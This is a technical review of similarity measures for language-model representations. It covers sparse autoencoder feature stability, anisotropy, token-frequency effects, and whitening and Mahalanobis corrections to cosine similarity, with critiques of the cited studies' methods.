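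In another experiment, computing the scores of a standard SAE trained on 50 million tokens by cosine, without changing its weights, raised its accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763. This is almost the same as the 0.766 of an SAE trained with cosine scores, which suggests that the standard SAE already had content directions that separate the classes, but differences in length obscured them. Switching to cosine scores after training is not a fix, however, because the share of variance explained fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

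The two dictionaries do differ when researchers remove features. Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 features most relevant to a concept and compared the effect on that concept with the side effects on other concepts. The intended effect was 21.8 times as large as the side effects with cosine scoring, but only 1.4 times as large with the standard SAE.

The size of the gain from cosine scoring is uncertain. In three experiments with the same stated settings, including 50 million training tokens, cosine scoring was 7 to 12 points more accurate than the standard SAE. But the standard SAE's own accuracy varied by more than that between experiments, at 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731. The gain was 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of two Pythia models and Falcon-7B, which use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm.

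Cosine scoring also raised accuracy under plain TopK, from 0.731 to 0.802, even though the length of a hidden state hardly affects which features TopK selects. The lengths of the encoder vectors partly explain this. In the standard SAE, a few features with long encoder vectors were active on most tokens, and 92% of features never activated, compared with 6% under cosine scoring. Giving every encoder vector length 1 brought some features back but lowered accuracy to 0.645, so inactive features are not the whole explanation.

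### Which tokens have long hidden states?

Naihin and Stambler do not identify the tokens in the top quarter, so it is unknown whether they are frequent, rare or attention sinks. When the standard SAE's unmatched features were active, the average length of the hidden state was 9,689, or 48 times the average for all tokens. At most one token in 48 can be that long, so a small group within the top quarter probably accounts for many of the activations.

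Attention sinks are a possible explanation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found massive activations on the first token of diverse inputs in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family as Qwen3-8B. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), massive activations arise in early blocks and persist until close to the end of the network, which would include layer 18 of Qwen3-8B's 36. A few such tokens could use most of a BatchTopK budget. For example, a batch of 2,048 tokens with an average of 80 features per token allows 163,840 active features in total, and 20 first tokens with 5,000 active features each would use 61% of them.

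But sinks cannot make up a quarter of the tokens, and nobody has sorted the rest by frequency. The experiments therefore show an effect of vector length, but whether token frequency also plays a role is still an open question. Repeating the analysis without the first position, and within groups of equally common tokens, would do much to settle it.

The reconstruction figures for this quarter also look odd. The standard SAE's error on these tokens was about 185 times the variance within the quarter. An error that large is compatible with explaining 77% of the variance overall only if the variance within the quarter is less than 0.5% of the total, which would mean that a quarter of all tokens had nearly the same hidden state. The two figures may come from different samples of tokens.

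### Common token patterns fill the dictionary

Token frequency has a more direct route into an SAE. Training minimises the average error over running text, so a pattern that occurs often counts for more. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model the loss as

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i)

where p_i is how often pattern i occurs and L_i(n_i) is the error on it when the SAE gives it n_i features. If one feature is enough for each pattern, an SAE with N features does best by learning the N most common patterns. Learning one that occurs on every twentieth token then reduces the loss 50,000 times as much as learning one that occurs once in a million tokens.

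Dooms and Wilhelm (*Tokenized SAEs*, 2025) argue that the common patterns are mostly single tokens and short sequences. They studied a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. When they ran the model on each token in the vocabulary, preceded only by the marker that begins a text, 76% of the SAE's features responded to at least one token. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The SAE also reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

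This happens partly because a hidden state resembles the one its token would have with no context, even in deep layers. An SAE can therefore cut much of its error by memorising tokens. To make that unnecessary, Dooms and Wilhelm add a learned vector for each token t to the reconstruction:

x̂ = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + T(t)

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder direction, and T(t) comes from a lookup table with one vector per token. The table's initial values are the hidden states of tokens without context. The features then need to reconstruct only what the context adds.

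The tokenised SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features, and they trained 6 to 10 times faster. Under 5% of their features responded to any token by itself, but this was nearly certain to happen because the table already supplies what the features would otherwise have to reconstruct for a lone token. A blind rating of 20 features per SAE provides better evidence. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs. Dooms and Wilhelm call this result preliminary because the sample is small.

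The gain in reconstruction also comes with many more parameters. GPT-2's table has 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers, or 38.6 million parameters, about twice as many as the rest of the SAE. The comparison matched the number of active features but not the number of parameters.

Of the SAE evidence here, this bears most directly on token frequency, but Dooms and Wilhelm did not vary frequency. The table gives vectors to all tokens, both common and rare, so its benefits show that token identity takes up many features, but not that frequency is the reason. Training SAEs on text with altered token frequencies, as Puccetti and colleagues did with BERT, would test the frequency explanation.

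### Similar decoder directions within one SAE

A cosine close to 1 between neighbouring decoder directions may mean that an SAE has split one feature into many. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, and the SAEs used many features, each covering a short arc. With 24 evenly spaced features, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.97. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones because a single common feature of this kind took up so much of its capacity. The problem may not arise in practice, because SAEs stopped splitting the feature early when the points also varied in distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real models resemble.

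A decoder cosine that is high but below 1 is better evidence of what two features add to the hidden state than of when they are active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.42 between decoder cosines and the similarity of the features' text descriptions. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of 0.21. In a sample of text, they activated 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Yet adding either decoder direction to the hidden state changed the model's next-token scores in nearly the same way, with a cosine of 0.94 between the two changes.

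Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. They chose the example to illustrate it, but in a wider sample of feature pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places. Neighbouring features may therefore share an effect on the output while responding to different contexts.

Encoder vectors are a poor alternative for comparing meanings, partly because of anisotropy. Hidden states cluster around a large shared offset, so a feature whose encoder vector pointed along that offset would be active on almost every token. Sparse features therefore have encoder vectors nearly perpendicular to the offset, whatever the features represent.

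### Do the same features appear in a second run?

If SAE features are a model's real units, retraining an SAE from different random starting weights should recover them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two SAEs of 32,768 features on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

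Only 42% of the features were shared between runs, and only 30% in larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single run probably misses meaningful features.

The threshold of 0.7 is well above chance in 768 dimensions, where the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.15. Chance matters more in narrower models. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an average best-match cosine of 0.73 in a model with a width of 128, only 2.4 times the value for random dictionaries. In the same paper, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when separate runs still matched no better than random dictionaries. The match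 between runs kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a second run would find the same features.

Other training choices give more agreement. *Position* (Song et al., 2025) reports a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable training. This figure is an average similarity, while the 42% is the share of features above a threshold, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

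Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether one training run is enough to tell which features will recur in others. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if both other runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable, and with 256 only 3.4% were.

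The best predictor of stability was crowding, a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Activation frequency was a much weaker predictor, at 61%, and adding it to crowding barely improved the prediction. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, that every run would have to find the isolated features.

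Since crowding and stability both come from decoder cosines, crowded features might find a match simply because there are more directions nearby. Lim and colleagues ran several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate the other SAE's decoder directions at random, keeping the angles among them | No pair reached 0.7, and crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance |
| Repeat the analysis within ten groups of features that are active about equally often | Crowding predicted stability about equally well in each |
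| Correlate the activations of matched features | Median correlation of 0.90 |
| Do the same with the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the same SAE, or a random feature active equally often | Median correlation of 0.03 or less |

The correlations are the most convincing evidence because they show that matched features respond to the same tokens. They also show how a crowded feature can be reproducible without being a duplicate. Its neighbours have similar decoder directions but are active on different tokens, as in the sharding that Zhang and Wang describe.

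A random rotation is a weak check on whether two SAEs have learned corresponding features. Two SAEs trained on the same anisotropic hidden states will both have many decoder directions where the variance is greatest. Rotating one of them at random removes this shared orientation along with any real correspondence, so a drop in similarity could come from either. Random directions drawn with the same covariance as the hidden states would be a fairer comparison.

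The frequency groups also don't isolate token frequency, because they group features by how often each is active, and a feature for formal writing can be active as often as one for commas. Lim and colleagues also kept the first position in each text, where hidden states were 9 times the median length in Pythia-70M and 34 times in GPT-2. They did not test whether leaving it out changes the results. All runs used the data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

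### Matching directions without matching effects

A decoder direction can match a concept almost perfectly even though the SAE never uses that feature for the concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrates this in a toy model where the right answers are known. The model compresses 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained one good SAE and one deliberately poor one on the model's hidden states, and counted a concept as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. He then presented each concept alone, removed the matching feature and checked whether the model's output changed.

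The good SAE recovered all 22 concepts, but 2 of the matching features, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were causally inert, meaning that they never activated when their concept was present, so removing them did nothing. The poor SAE recovered 18 concepts, with 3 inert matches. According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold were inert. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matches were inert, but only one of those 17 had passed the threshold.

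The inert matches occur because the toy model stores some concepts in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learns one feature for both. An SAE allows only positive activations, so the feature responds to one concept and never to its opposite. Ignoring the sign of the cosine makes a value near −1 count as a perfect match, so keeping the sign would have ruled out all five. A feature that is useless for monitoring a concept can still be effective for steering it. Subtracting the feature's direction raised the output for one of the unmatched concepts 310 times as much as it changed the others.

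Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts, each with eight prompts that show the concept and eight that do not. He took the difference of means for each concept and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matches was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often matches are inert.

One feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cosines were positive for some concepts and negative for others, with absolute values between 0.30 and 0.70. Bal leaves the cause open, but anisotropy could produce this pattern. The difference between two averages of eight hidden states contains noise with covariance Σ/4, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. This noise lies mostly along the directions in which hidden states vary most, and its sign is random. A feature that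 points along one of those directions would match many unrelated concepts, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. Recomputing the concept directions from several hundred prompts per concept would shrink the noise and show whether the feature still matches so many concepts.

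## Centring, standardising and whitening

When one direction dominates a set of hidden states, a feature that points along it can match concepts as different as astronomy and law. Researchers try to prevent such matches by transforming vectors before comparing them. The four common corrections all estimate the mean μ of a reference set, usually a large sample of hidden states. All but the weakest also use some or all of the set's covariance Σ. A corrected cosine therefore depends on the reference set as well as on the two vectors.

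### Centring

The weakest correction subtracts the mean:

x′ = x − μ

Centring requires estimating only 4,096 numbers in a model with a width of 4,096. It removes the shared offset but does not change the variance in any direction, so it would not be enough for a model like Qwen3-8B.

Centring has no effect on a difference of means, because the mean μ cancels in (a − μ) − (b − μ) = a − b. It doesn't affect the weights of a probe with a freely fitted bias either, because the bias absorbs the shift. A high cosine between two concept directions of these kinds therefore cannot be due to the offset of the hidden states, but it can still be due to unequal variance.

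LayerNorm, the normalisation in GPT-2 and Pythia, subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates, not μ. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes this step as multiplication by M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a vector of ones. The step removes only the part of each vector that lies along the all-ones direction, so a shared offset in any other direction remains.

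### Removing the leading components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that centring was not enough for older word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe. In the five sets they tabulate, the mean was between a quarter and just over half as long as the average vector. After they subtracted it, a few directions (about 8 out of 300) still held much of the length of most word vectors. They therefore also removed the D directions with the largest variance:

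x″ = x′ − Σ_{i≤D} (u_i · x′) u_i

Here u_1, u_2 and so on are the principal components of the centred vectors. The published formula uses u_i · x instead of u_i · x′, which would leave every vector with the same small component along each removed direction. The paper's rule of thumb is to set D to about d/100, or 3 for vectors with 300 coordinates.

Mu and Viswanath tested the method on seven sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Agreement with the ratings rose by an average of 1.7 points out of 100. GloVe's largest gain was on a set of rare words, where its score rose from 46.4 to 52.0. Its score on another set fell from 77.0 to 74.4, although Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement as consistent.

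The method is usually justified by appeal to word frequency. Mu and Viswanath plotted words by their first two components and found a visible relation with how common the words are. According to *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), word frequency arguably has little to do with meaning, so removing the directions that encode it should make cosines reflect meaning better. The evidence does not isolate the effect of frequency, because the method also removes everything else those directions encode. Parupudi's results show the risk, since removing ten leading directions made cosine slightly worse in the models with more evenly spread variance. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) also object that the method discards information and requires choosing D for each model.

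### Standardising

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σ_j:

z_j = (x_j − μ_j) / σ_j

Standardising needs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and it discards nothing. It works well when the dominant directions are single coordinates, like the rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet, but it cannot correct a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Standardising leaves the variances and correlation unchanged, so the variance is still 1.99 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1), a ratio of 199.

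### Whitening

Whitening equalises the variance in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. It multiplies the centred vector by a matrix W:

z = W(x − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

To find W, researchers decompose the covariance as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them. PCA whitening rotates the vectors so that these components become the axes, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates back to the original axes, so W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ = Σ^(−1/2).

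There are infinitely many other choices. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that all whitening matrices for the same Σ differ only by a rotation. Rotations do not change angles, so every method gives the same whitened cosine:

cos_w(x, y) = x′ᵀΣ⁻¹y′ / √(x′ᵀΣ⁻¹x′ · y′ᵀΣ⁻¹y′)

ZCA keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals, measured by average squared distance. Ono and colleagues chose it for this reason when they corrected a test of social bias. But the test uses only cosines, so PCA whitening would have given the same results.

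Whitening requires estimating many more values than centring or standardising, since the covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries at a width of 4,096. It also magnifies the directions in which hidden states barely vary, including any noise there, which can produce false patterns.

Even with a perfect estimate, whitening corrects only the mean and covariance, and a few extreme vectors can make the correction unsuitable for all the others. Suppose one token in a thousand is an attention sink with a value of 5,000 in some coordinate, while ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 1 there. The overall standard deviation is then about 158, so both whitening and standardising shrink the differences between ordinary tokens in that coordinate to less than a hundredth of their size.

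### Why there is no default metric

A researcher might hope to avoid these choices by using the model's own coordinates, but the coordinates are partly arbitrary. Suppose the next layer computes y = Ah from a hidden state h. For any invertible matrix D, one can replace h with Dh and A with AD⁻¹. The output is still AD⁻¹Dh = Ah, but the cosine between two hidden states u and v becomes

uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv), with G = DᵀD

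Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls G a choice of metric, meaning a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Plain cosine sets G to the identity matrix, and whitening sets it to Σ⁻¹.

Cain tested how much this matters in two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. He multiplied the last hidden layer by a matrix D and adjusted the classifier's weights to cancel the effect. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines changed by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs.

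About 16% of each digit's ten nearest neighbours also changed. He reports about 28%, which is too high because he subtracted the Jaccard overlap (the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in at least one list) from 1. An overlap of 0.72 means that two lists of ten share about 8.4 neighbours. With a stronger D, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the single nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the photographs.

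Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same freedom in recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the inner product. Doubling one coordinate of every item vector and halving the same coordinate of every user vector changes no prediction. One common training objective doesn't fix these scales, so the cosine between two items can depend on an arbitrary choice. In one extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

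A second objective penalises the sizes of the user and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does in language models. This fixes the scales, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues note that these cosines are not necessarily the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar problems, but their proofs and simulations cover only linear models.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, the coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely, because that would change the lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. His proof overlooks that stretching one coordinate and shrinking another could leave every length at 1. This can happen for a few specially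 placed vectors but not for a large set in general position, so his conclusion holds in practice. Language models usually learn unembedding vectors through inner products with no limit on length, so their cosines lack this protection.

### Which changes a transformer permits

Cain's transformation is not available everywhere in a language model. RMSNorm divides each hidden state by its length before it enters a block. Stretching some directions more than others would change that length by a factor that depends on the hidden state, and no fixed change to the next weights could undo this. The only transformations still available are rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform rescaling.

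The learned multipliers g in RMSNorm restrict the choice further, because they apply to individual coordinates. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that one can then only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm also permits reordering, but the signs must all flip together. In Sweeney's tests on seven models, permitted changes moved the output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which LayerNorm does not permit, moved the scores by 106.

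Moving the multipliers into the weights that read the normalised vector makes general rotations possible. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step and the rewriting that LayerNorm models need beforehand. According to *ARO* (2026), the embeddings, every layer and the output head must share one rotation because they all read from or add to the same residual stream.

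None of these changes affects a plain cosine between hidden states, because rotations preserve angles. The claim that cosines are arbitrary is therefore too strong for the residual stream. Reordering coordinates or flipping signs doesn't change standardised cosines either, but a general rotation can, because it changes which directions are divided by which standard deviation.

The wider freedom does exist in other parts of a transformer. The final score of token i is e_i · (g ⊙ x̂), where x̂ is the hidden state scaled to a fixed length. This equals (g ⊙ e_i) · x̂, so one can multiply every unembedding vector by g and remove g from the normalisation without changing any output. The cosines between token vectors do change, so two researchers who prepare the same model differently can get different nearest tokens. An attention head's value vectors, which carry the information the head copies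 between tokens, have even more freedom, because the head's output matrix can undo any invertible change to them.

A cosine can mislead even if no permitted change of coordinates affects it. For example, rogue dimensions dominate plain cosines in GPT-2, and rotating the model does not change this.

### Inverse covariance for differences, covariance for probes

Two corrected cosines, the whitened cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine, have similar formulas, but the first uses Σ⁻¹ and the second uses Σ. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) explain in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that Σ⁻¹ is for comparing data points and Σ is for comparing the weights used to score them.

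Suppose hidden states have two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, so Σ = diag(100, 1). Compare u = (5, 1) with v = (5, −1):

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | (25 − 1) / 26 | 0.92 | Do the vectors point the same way in the model's coordinates? |
| Whitened cosine | (0.25 − 1) / 1.25 | −0.60 | Are two displacements alike, relative to how much hidden states normally vary? |
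| Mahalanobis cosine | (2,500 − 1) / 2,501 | 0.999 | Do two probes give similar scores to the same hidden states? |

If u and v are differences of means, the shift of 5 along the first coordinate is only half a standard deviation. The shift of 1 along the second is a full standard deviation, and the two vectors shift in opposite directions there, so the whitened cosine is negative.

If u and v are probe weights, the probes compute 5x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − x₂. The first term has a standard deviation of 50 and the second only 1, so the probes give nearly the same scores, with a correlation of 0.999. The Mahalanobis cosine equals this correlation. Using the inverse covariance here would give −0.60, wrongly suggesting that the probes disagree.

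Another reason to compare displacements using Σ⁻¹ and probe weights using Σ is that both measures then stay the same under a change of coordinates D. A displacement u becomes Du and the covariance Σ becomes DΣDᵀ, so uᵀΣ⁻¹v is unchanged. Probe weights w must become (Dᵀ)⁻¹w to keep giving the same scores, so w₁ᵀΣw₂ is unchanged too. Neither measure would be invariant if the matrices were swapped.

The two measures agree when applied to the same concepts. The probe that best separates two classes (under standard assumptions) has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. If u and v are differences of means and the classes share this covariance, their best probes are (0.05, 1) and (0.05, −1). The Mahalanobis cosine between these probes is −0.60, the same as the whitened cosine between u and v.

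The choice of correction depends more on how a researcher uses a vector than on where it came from. A difference of means is a displacement when used as a steering vector, but it acts as probe weights when its inner product with hidden states is used to score them. In an SAE, encoder vectors score hidden states and decoder directions are displacements. Unembedding vectors also score hidden states, so Σ is the natural matrix for measuring whether two tokens get similar scores across contexts. Neither corrected cosine measures how a steering vector changes the model's output, because that also depends on the later layers.

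The example requires only unequal variance. Token frequency may contribute to the variance of real hidden states, but the cause of the variance doesn't affect the choice between the two matrices.

### Weighting tokens by their real frequency

For embedding and unembedding vectors, a researcher also has to decide how much weight to give each token. An ordinary average over the vocabulary weights all tokens equally, so the rarer half of a 50,000-token vocabulary gets half the weight, even though it makes up only about 6% of running text under Zipf's law.

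*Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two samples of words. The one drawn from a vocabulary list includes "scintillation", "rubato" and "skookum", while the one drawn from running text includes "the" several times, along with "of", "station" and "white".

Whether the mean is weighted by frequency has a large effect because common and rare tokens tend to occupy different regions. Suppose the 1,000 most common tokens are all at one point and the other 49,000 are all at another, a distance of 1 away. The unweighted mean is 0.98 from the common tokens and 0.02 from the rare ones, so subtracting it leaves the common tokens with a shared offset of 0.98, which makes them all look alike. Under Zipf's law, those 1,000 tokens make up about 66% of text, so the weighted mean is only 0.34 from them and 0.66 from the rare tokens, which now have the larger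 offset. No single mean can centre both groups, but the weighted mean suits common tokens better.

Zipfian whitening uses the frequency p(w) of each word w as its weight in both the mean and the covariance:

μ_p = Σ_w p(w) x_w

C_p = Σ_w p(w) (x_w − μ_p)(x_w − μ_p)ᵀ

The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary whitening, with C_p in place of Σ. Yokoi and colleagues compared the two on STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. They represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors:

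| Vectors | No correction | Centring, unweighted | Centring, weighted | Whitening, unweighted | Whitening, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 45.2 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| Word2Vec | 57.0 | 55.9 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT hidden states | 63.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa hidden states | 60.8 | 60.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

Weighting helped in every row. Removing the leading components, as Mu and Viswanath do, gave only 54.3 for GloVe and no improvement for Word2Vec.

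This comparison isolates token frequency better than most because it changes only the weights, not the vectors or the formula. It shows that frequency matters when researchers estimate a correction, but not how frequency affected the vectors during training.

The gains may also be smaller for interpretability. Yokoi and colleagues found that Zipfian whitening makes the vectors of rarer words longer, which gives those words more weight in a sentence average. Part of the improvement could therefore come from giving a common word like "the" less influence than a rare one like "isotropy". The cosine between two single token vectors ignores their lengths, so it would not benefit in that way. Yokoi and colleagues mention word-level tests only as future work.

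Yokoi and colleagues also argue that frequency-weighted symmetry predicts performance. Across original and corrected versions of three sets of word vectors, the evenness of the weighted variance had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the STS-B score, compared with −0.07 for the average cosine. But much of the 0.90 correlation probably comes from the corrected versions, because Zipfian whitening makes the weighted variance even by construction and also produces high scores.

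Hidden states from running text need no extra frequency weights, because each token already appears in the sample as often as it occurs in the text. An ordinary mean over the sample is therefore a frequency-weighted mean over the vocabulary. To get the unweighted results for BERT and RoBERTa, Yokoi and colleagues had to undo this weighting by scaling each hidden state by the reciprocal of its word's frequency. But a researcher who runs the model once on each word in a list gets an unweighted sample of hidden states.

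### Estimating the mean and covariance

Ono and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance once for each model, using 100,000 samples of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and reused the estimates for every test. In GPT-2, whitening lowered the average cosine between random vectors from 0.997 to nearly zero. Whitening forces the reference vectors to have zero mean and equal variance, so this drop was almost certain to happen and is not evidence that the new cosines reflect meaning better.

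General text is a sensible reference for measuring how unusual a displacement is. If the covariance is estimated only from the texts that define a concept, it also includes the difference between the two classes. Ying and colleagues show that when the classes are equally large, this adds ¼δδᵀ to the within-class covariance, where δ is the difference between the class means. Whitening then shrinks the direction the researcher wants to study, leaving the class means less than two standard deviations apart, however far apart they were before.

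The number of samples matters, as well as their source. After centring, n samples vary in at most n − 1 directions. With 1,000 hidden states and a width of 4,096, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so Σ has no inverse.

The problem persists even when samples moderately outnumber dimensions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many independent samples as dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening would then magnify some directions nearly six times as much as others purely by chance. With 100,000 independent samples and GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the range narrows to between 0.83 and 1.18. Hidden states from the same passage are not independent, so the real errors are larger.

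The usual remedy is regularisation. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) gives a common form, which adds a small constant ε to every variance before inverting:

W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ

A direction that the sample does not cover has an estimated variance of zero, so whitening multiplies it by 1/√ε. The weight of every such direction therefore depends on the researcher's choice of ε rather than on the data.

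In the example with u = (5, 1) and v = (5, −1), suppose the sample happens to show no variation in the second coordinate. The whitened cosine is then −0.995 with a regulariser of ε = 0.01, −0.60 with ε = 1, 0.39 with ε = 10, and 0.85 with ε = 100. Keeping only the leading components instead removes the second coordinate and gives a cosine of exactly 1. A whitened cosine from a small sample therefore means little unless the researcher reports the regulariser and shows that other reasonable values give a similar result.

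Shrinkage, a related method, mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, often a multiple of the identity. The Ledoit–Wolf version chooses the proportions from the data. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, note that whitened inner products are exactly invariant to changes of coordinates only without shrinkage. This matters little in the residual stream, because adding a multiple of the identity preserves invariance to rotations.

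Ying and colleagues tested how much the choice of covariance estimator affects how well the Mahalanobis cosine predicts probe transfer between datasets. In their main test, the cosine explained 98% of the variation in performance with either the full covariance or the Ledoit–Wolf estimate, but only 44% with just the variance of each coordinate, which is what standardising uses. On general language benchmarks, the same change reduced the figure from 94% to 0.2%, so the correlations between coordinates were essential.

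The agreement between the full and Ledoit–Wolf estimates does not extend to whitened cosines. The Mahalanobis cosine multiplies by Σ, so directions with little estimated variance contribute little. Whitening divides by the variance, which gives the most weight to these directions, the hardest ones to estimate. Rare words make this worse for token vectors. Yokoi and colleagues warn that the vectors of rare words are often far from their final positions even after long training, and that dividing by very small singular values is numerically unstable.

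## When whitening produces the pattern it appears to reveal

Whitening gives a set of vectors equal variance in every direction, and this alone can make most of them nearly perpendicular. A researcher who finds perpendicular concepts after whitening a model's vectors may therefore have learned little about the model. The best-known dispute over this began with *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which used whitening to define an inner product under which independent concepts are perpendicular.

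### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender or "king" and "roi" for language. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values exists, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be switched to both French and Russian at once.

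If two concepts are separable, it should be possible to steer one without changing the other. Adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes the log odds of "roi" against "king" by v · (e_roi − e_king), where e is a token's unembedding vector. A steering vector that changes gender but not language must therefore have an inner product of zero with the language difference, e_roi − e_king. This follows from the softmax, but it does not determine the angle between the language difference and the gender difference, e_queen − e_king.

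Park and colleagues fix that angle by definition. They look for a matrix M such that uᵀMv = 0 whenever u and v are token differences for separable concepts, and they call uᵀMv the causal inner product. Mu then works as a steering vector for the concept that u represents. To find M, they assume that a token drawn at random from the vocabulary has uncorrelated scores along two separable steering vectors. Learning that a random word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, (Mu)ᵀΣ(Mv) = 0, where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. With M = Σ⁻¹, both this condition and the one that defines M become uᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0.

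The causal inner product is therefore an ordinary inner product between whitened token differences. The conditions leave d numbers free, so Σ⁻¹ is only one possible solution, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing those numbers. Weighting tokens by frequency, as in Zipfian whitening, would also change the angles.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" estimates 27 concept directions in LLaMA-2 7B, each from 4 to 63 word pairs. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but most separable pairs were nearly perpendicular under plain cosine too. The clearest improvement was for the direction that runs from common words to less common synonyms, such as from "bad" to "terrible". It had high plain cosines with many separable concepts, and much lower ones after whitening. Synonyms have roughly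 the same meaning, so the direction comes close to isolating word frequency, though "terrible" is also stronger than "bad". Whitening would also shrink an overlap along any other high-variance direction.

Related concepts, such as different verb endings, kept larger cosines after whitening, which could reflect either preserved meaning or shared words. Suppose all token vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The differences "adding" minus "add" and "added" minus "add" then have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract the vector for "add". Averages over many verbs also give 0.5 if both lists use the same verbs. In the published examples, "accept" appears in several of the verb lists. The English–French direction was also related to French–German and French–Spanish but not to German–Spanish, as we would expect if shared French words caused the similarity.

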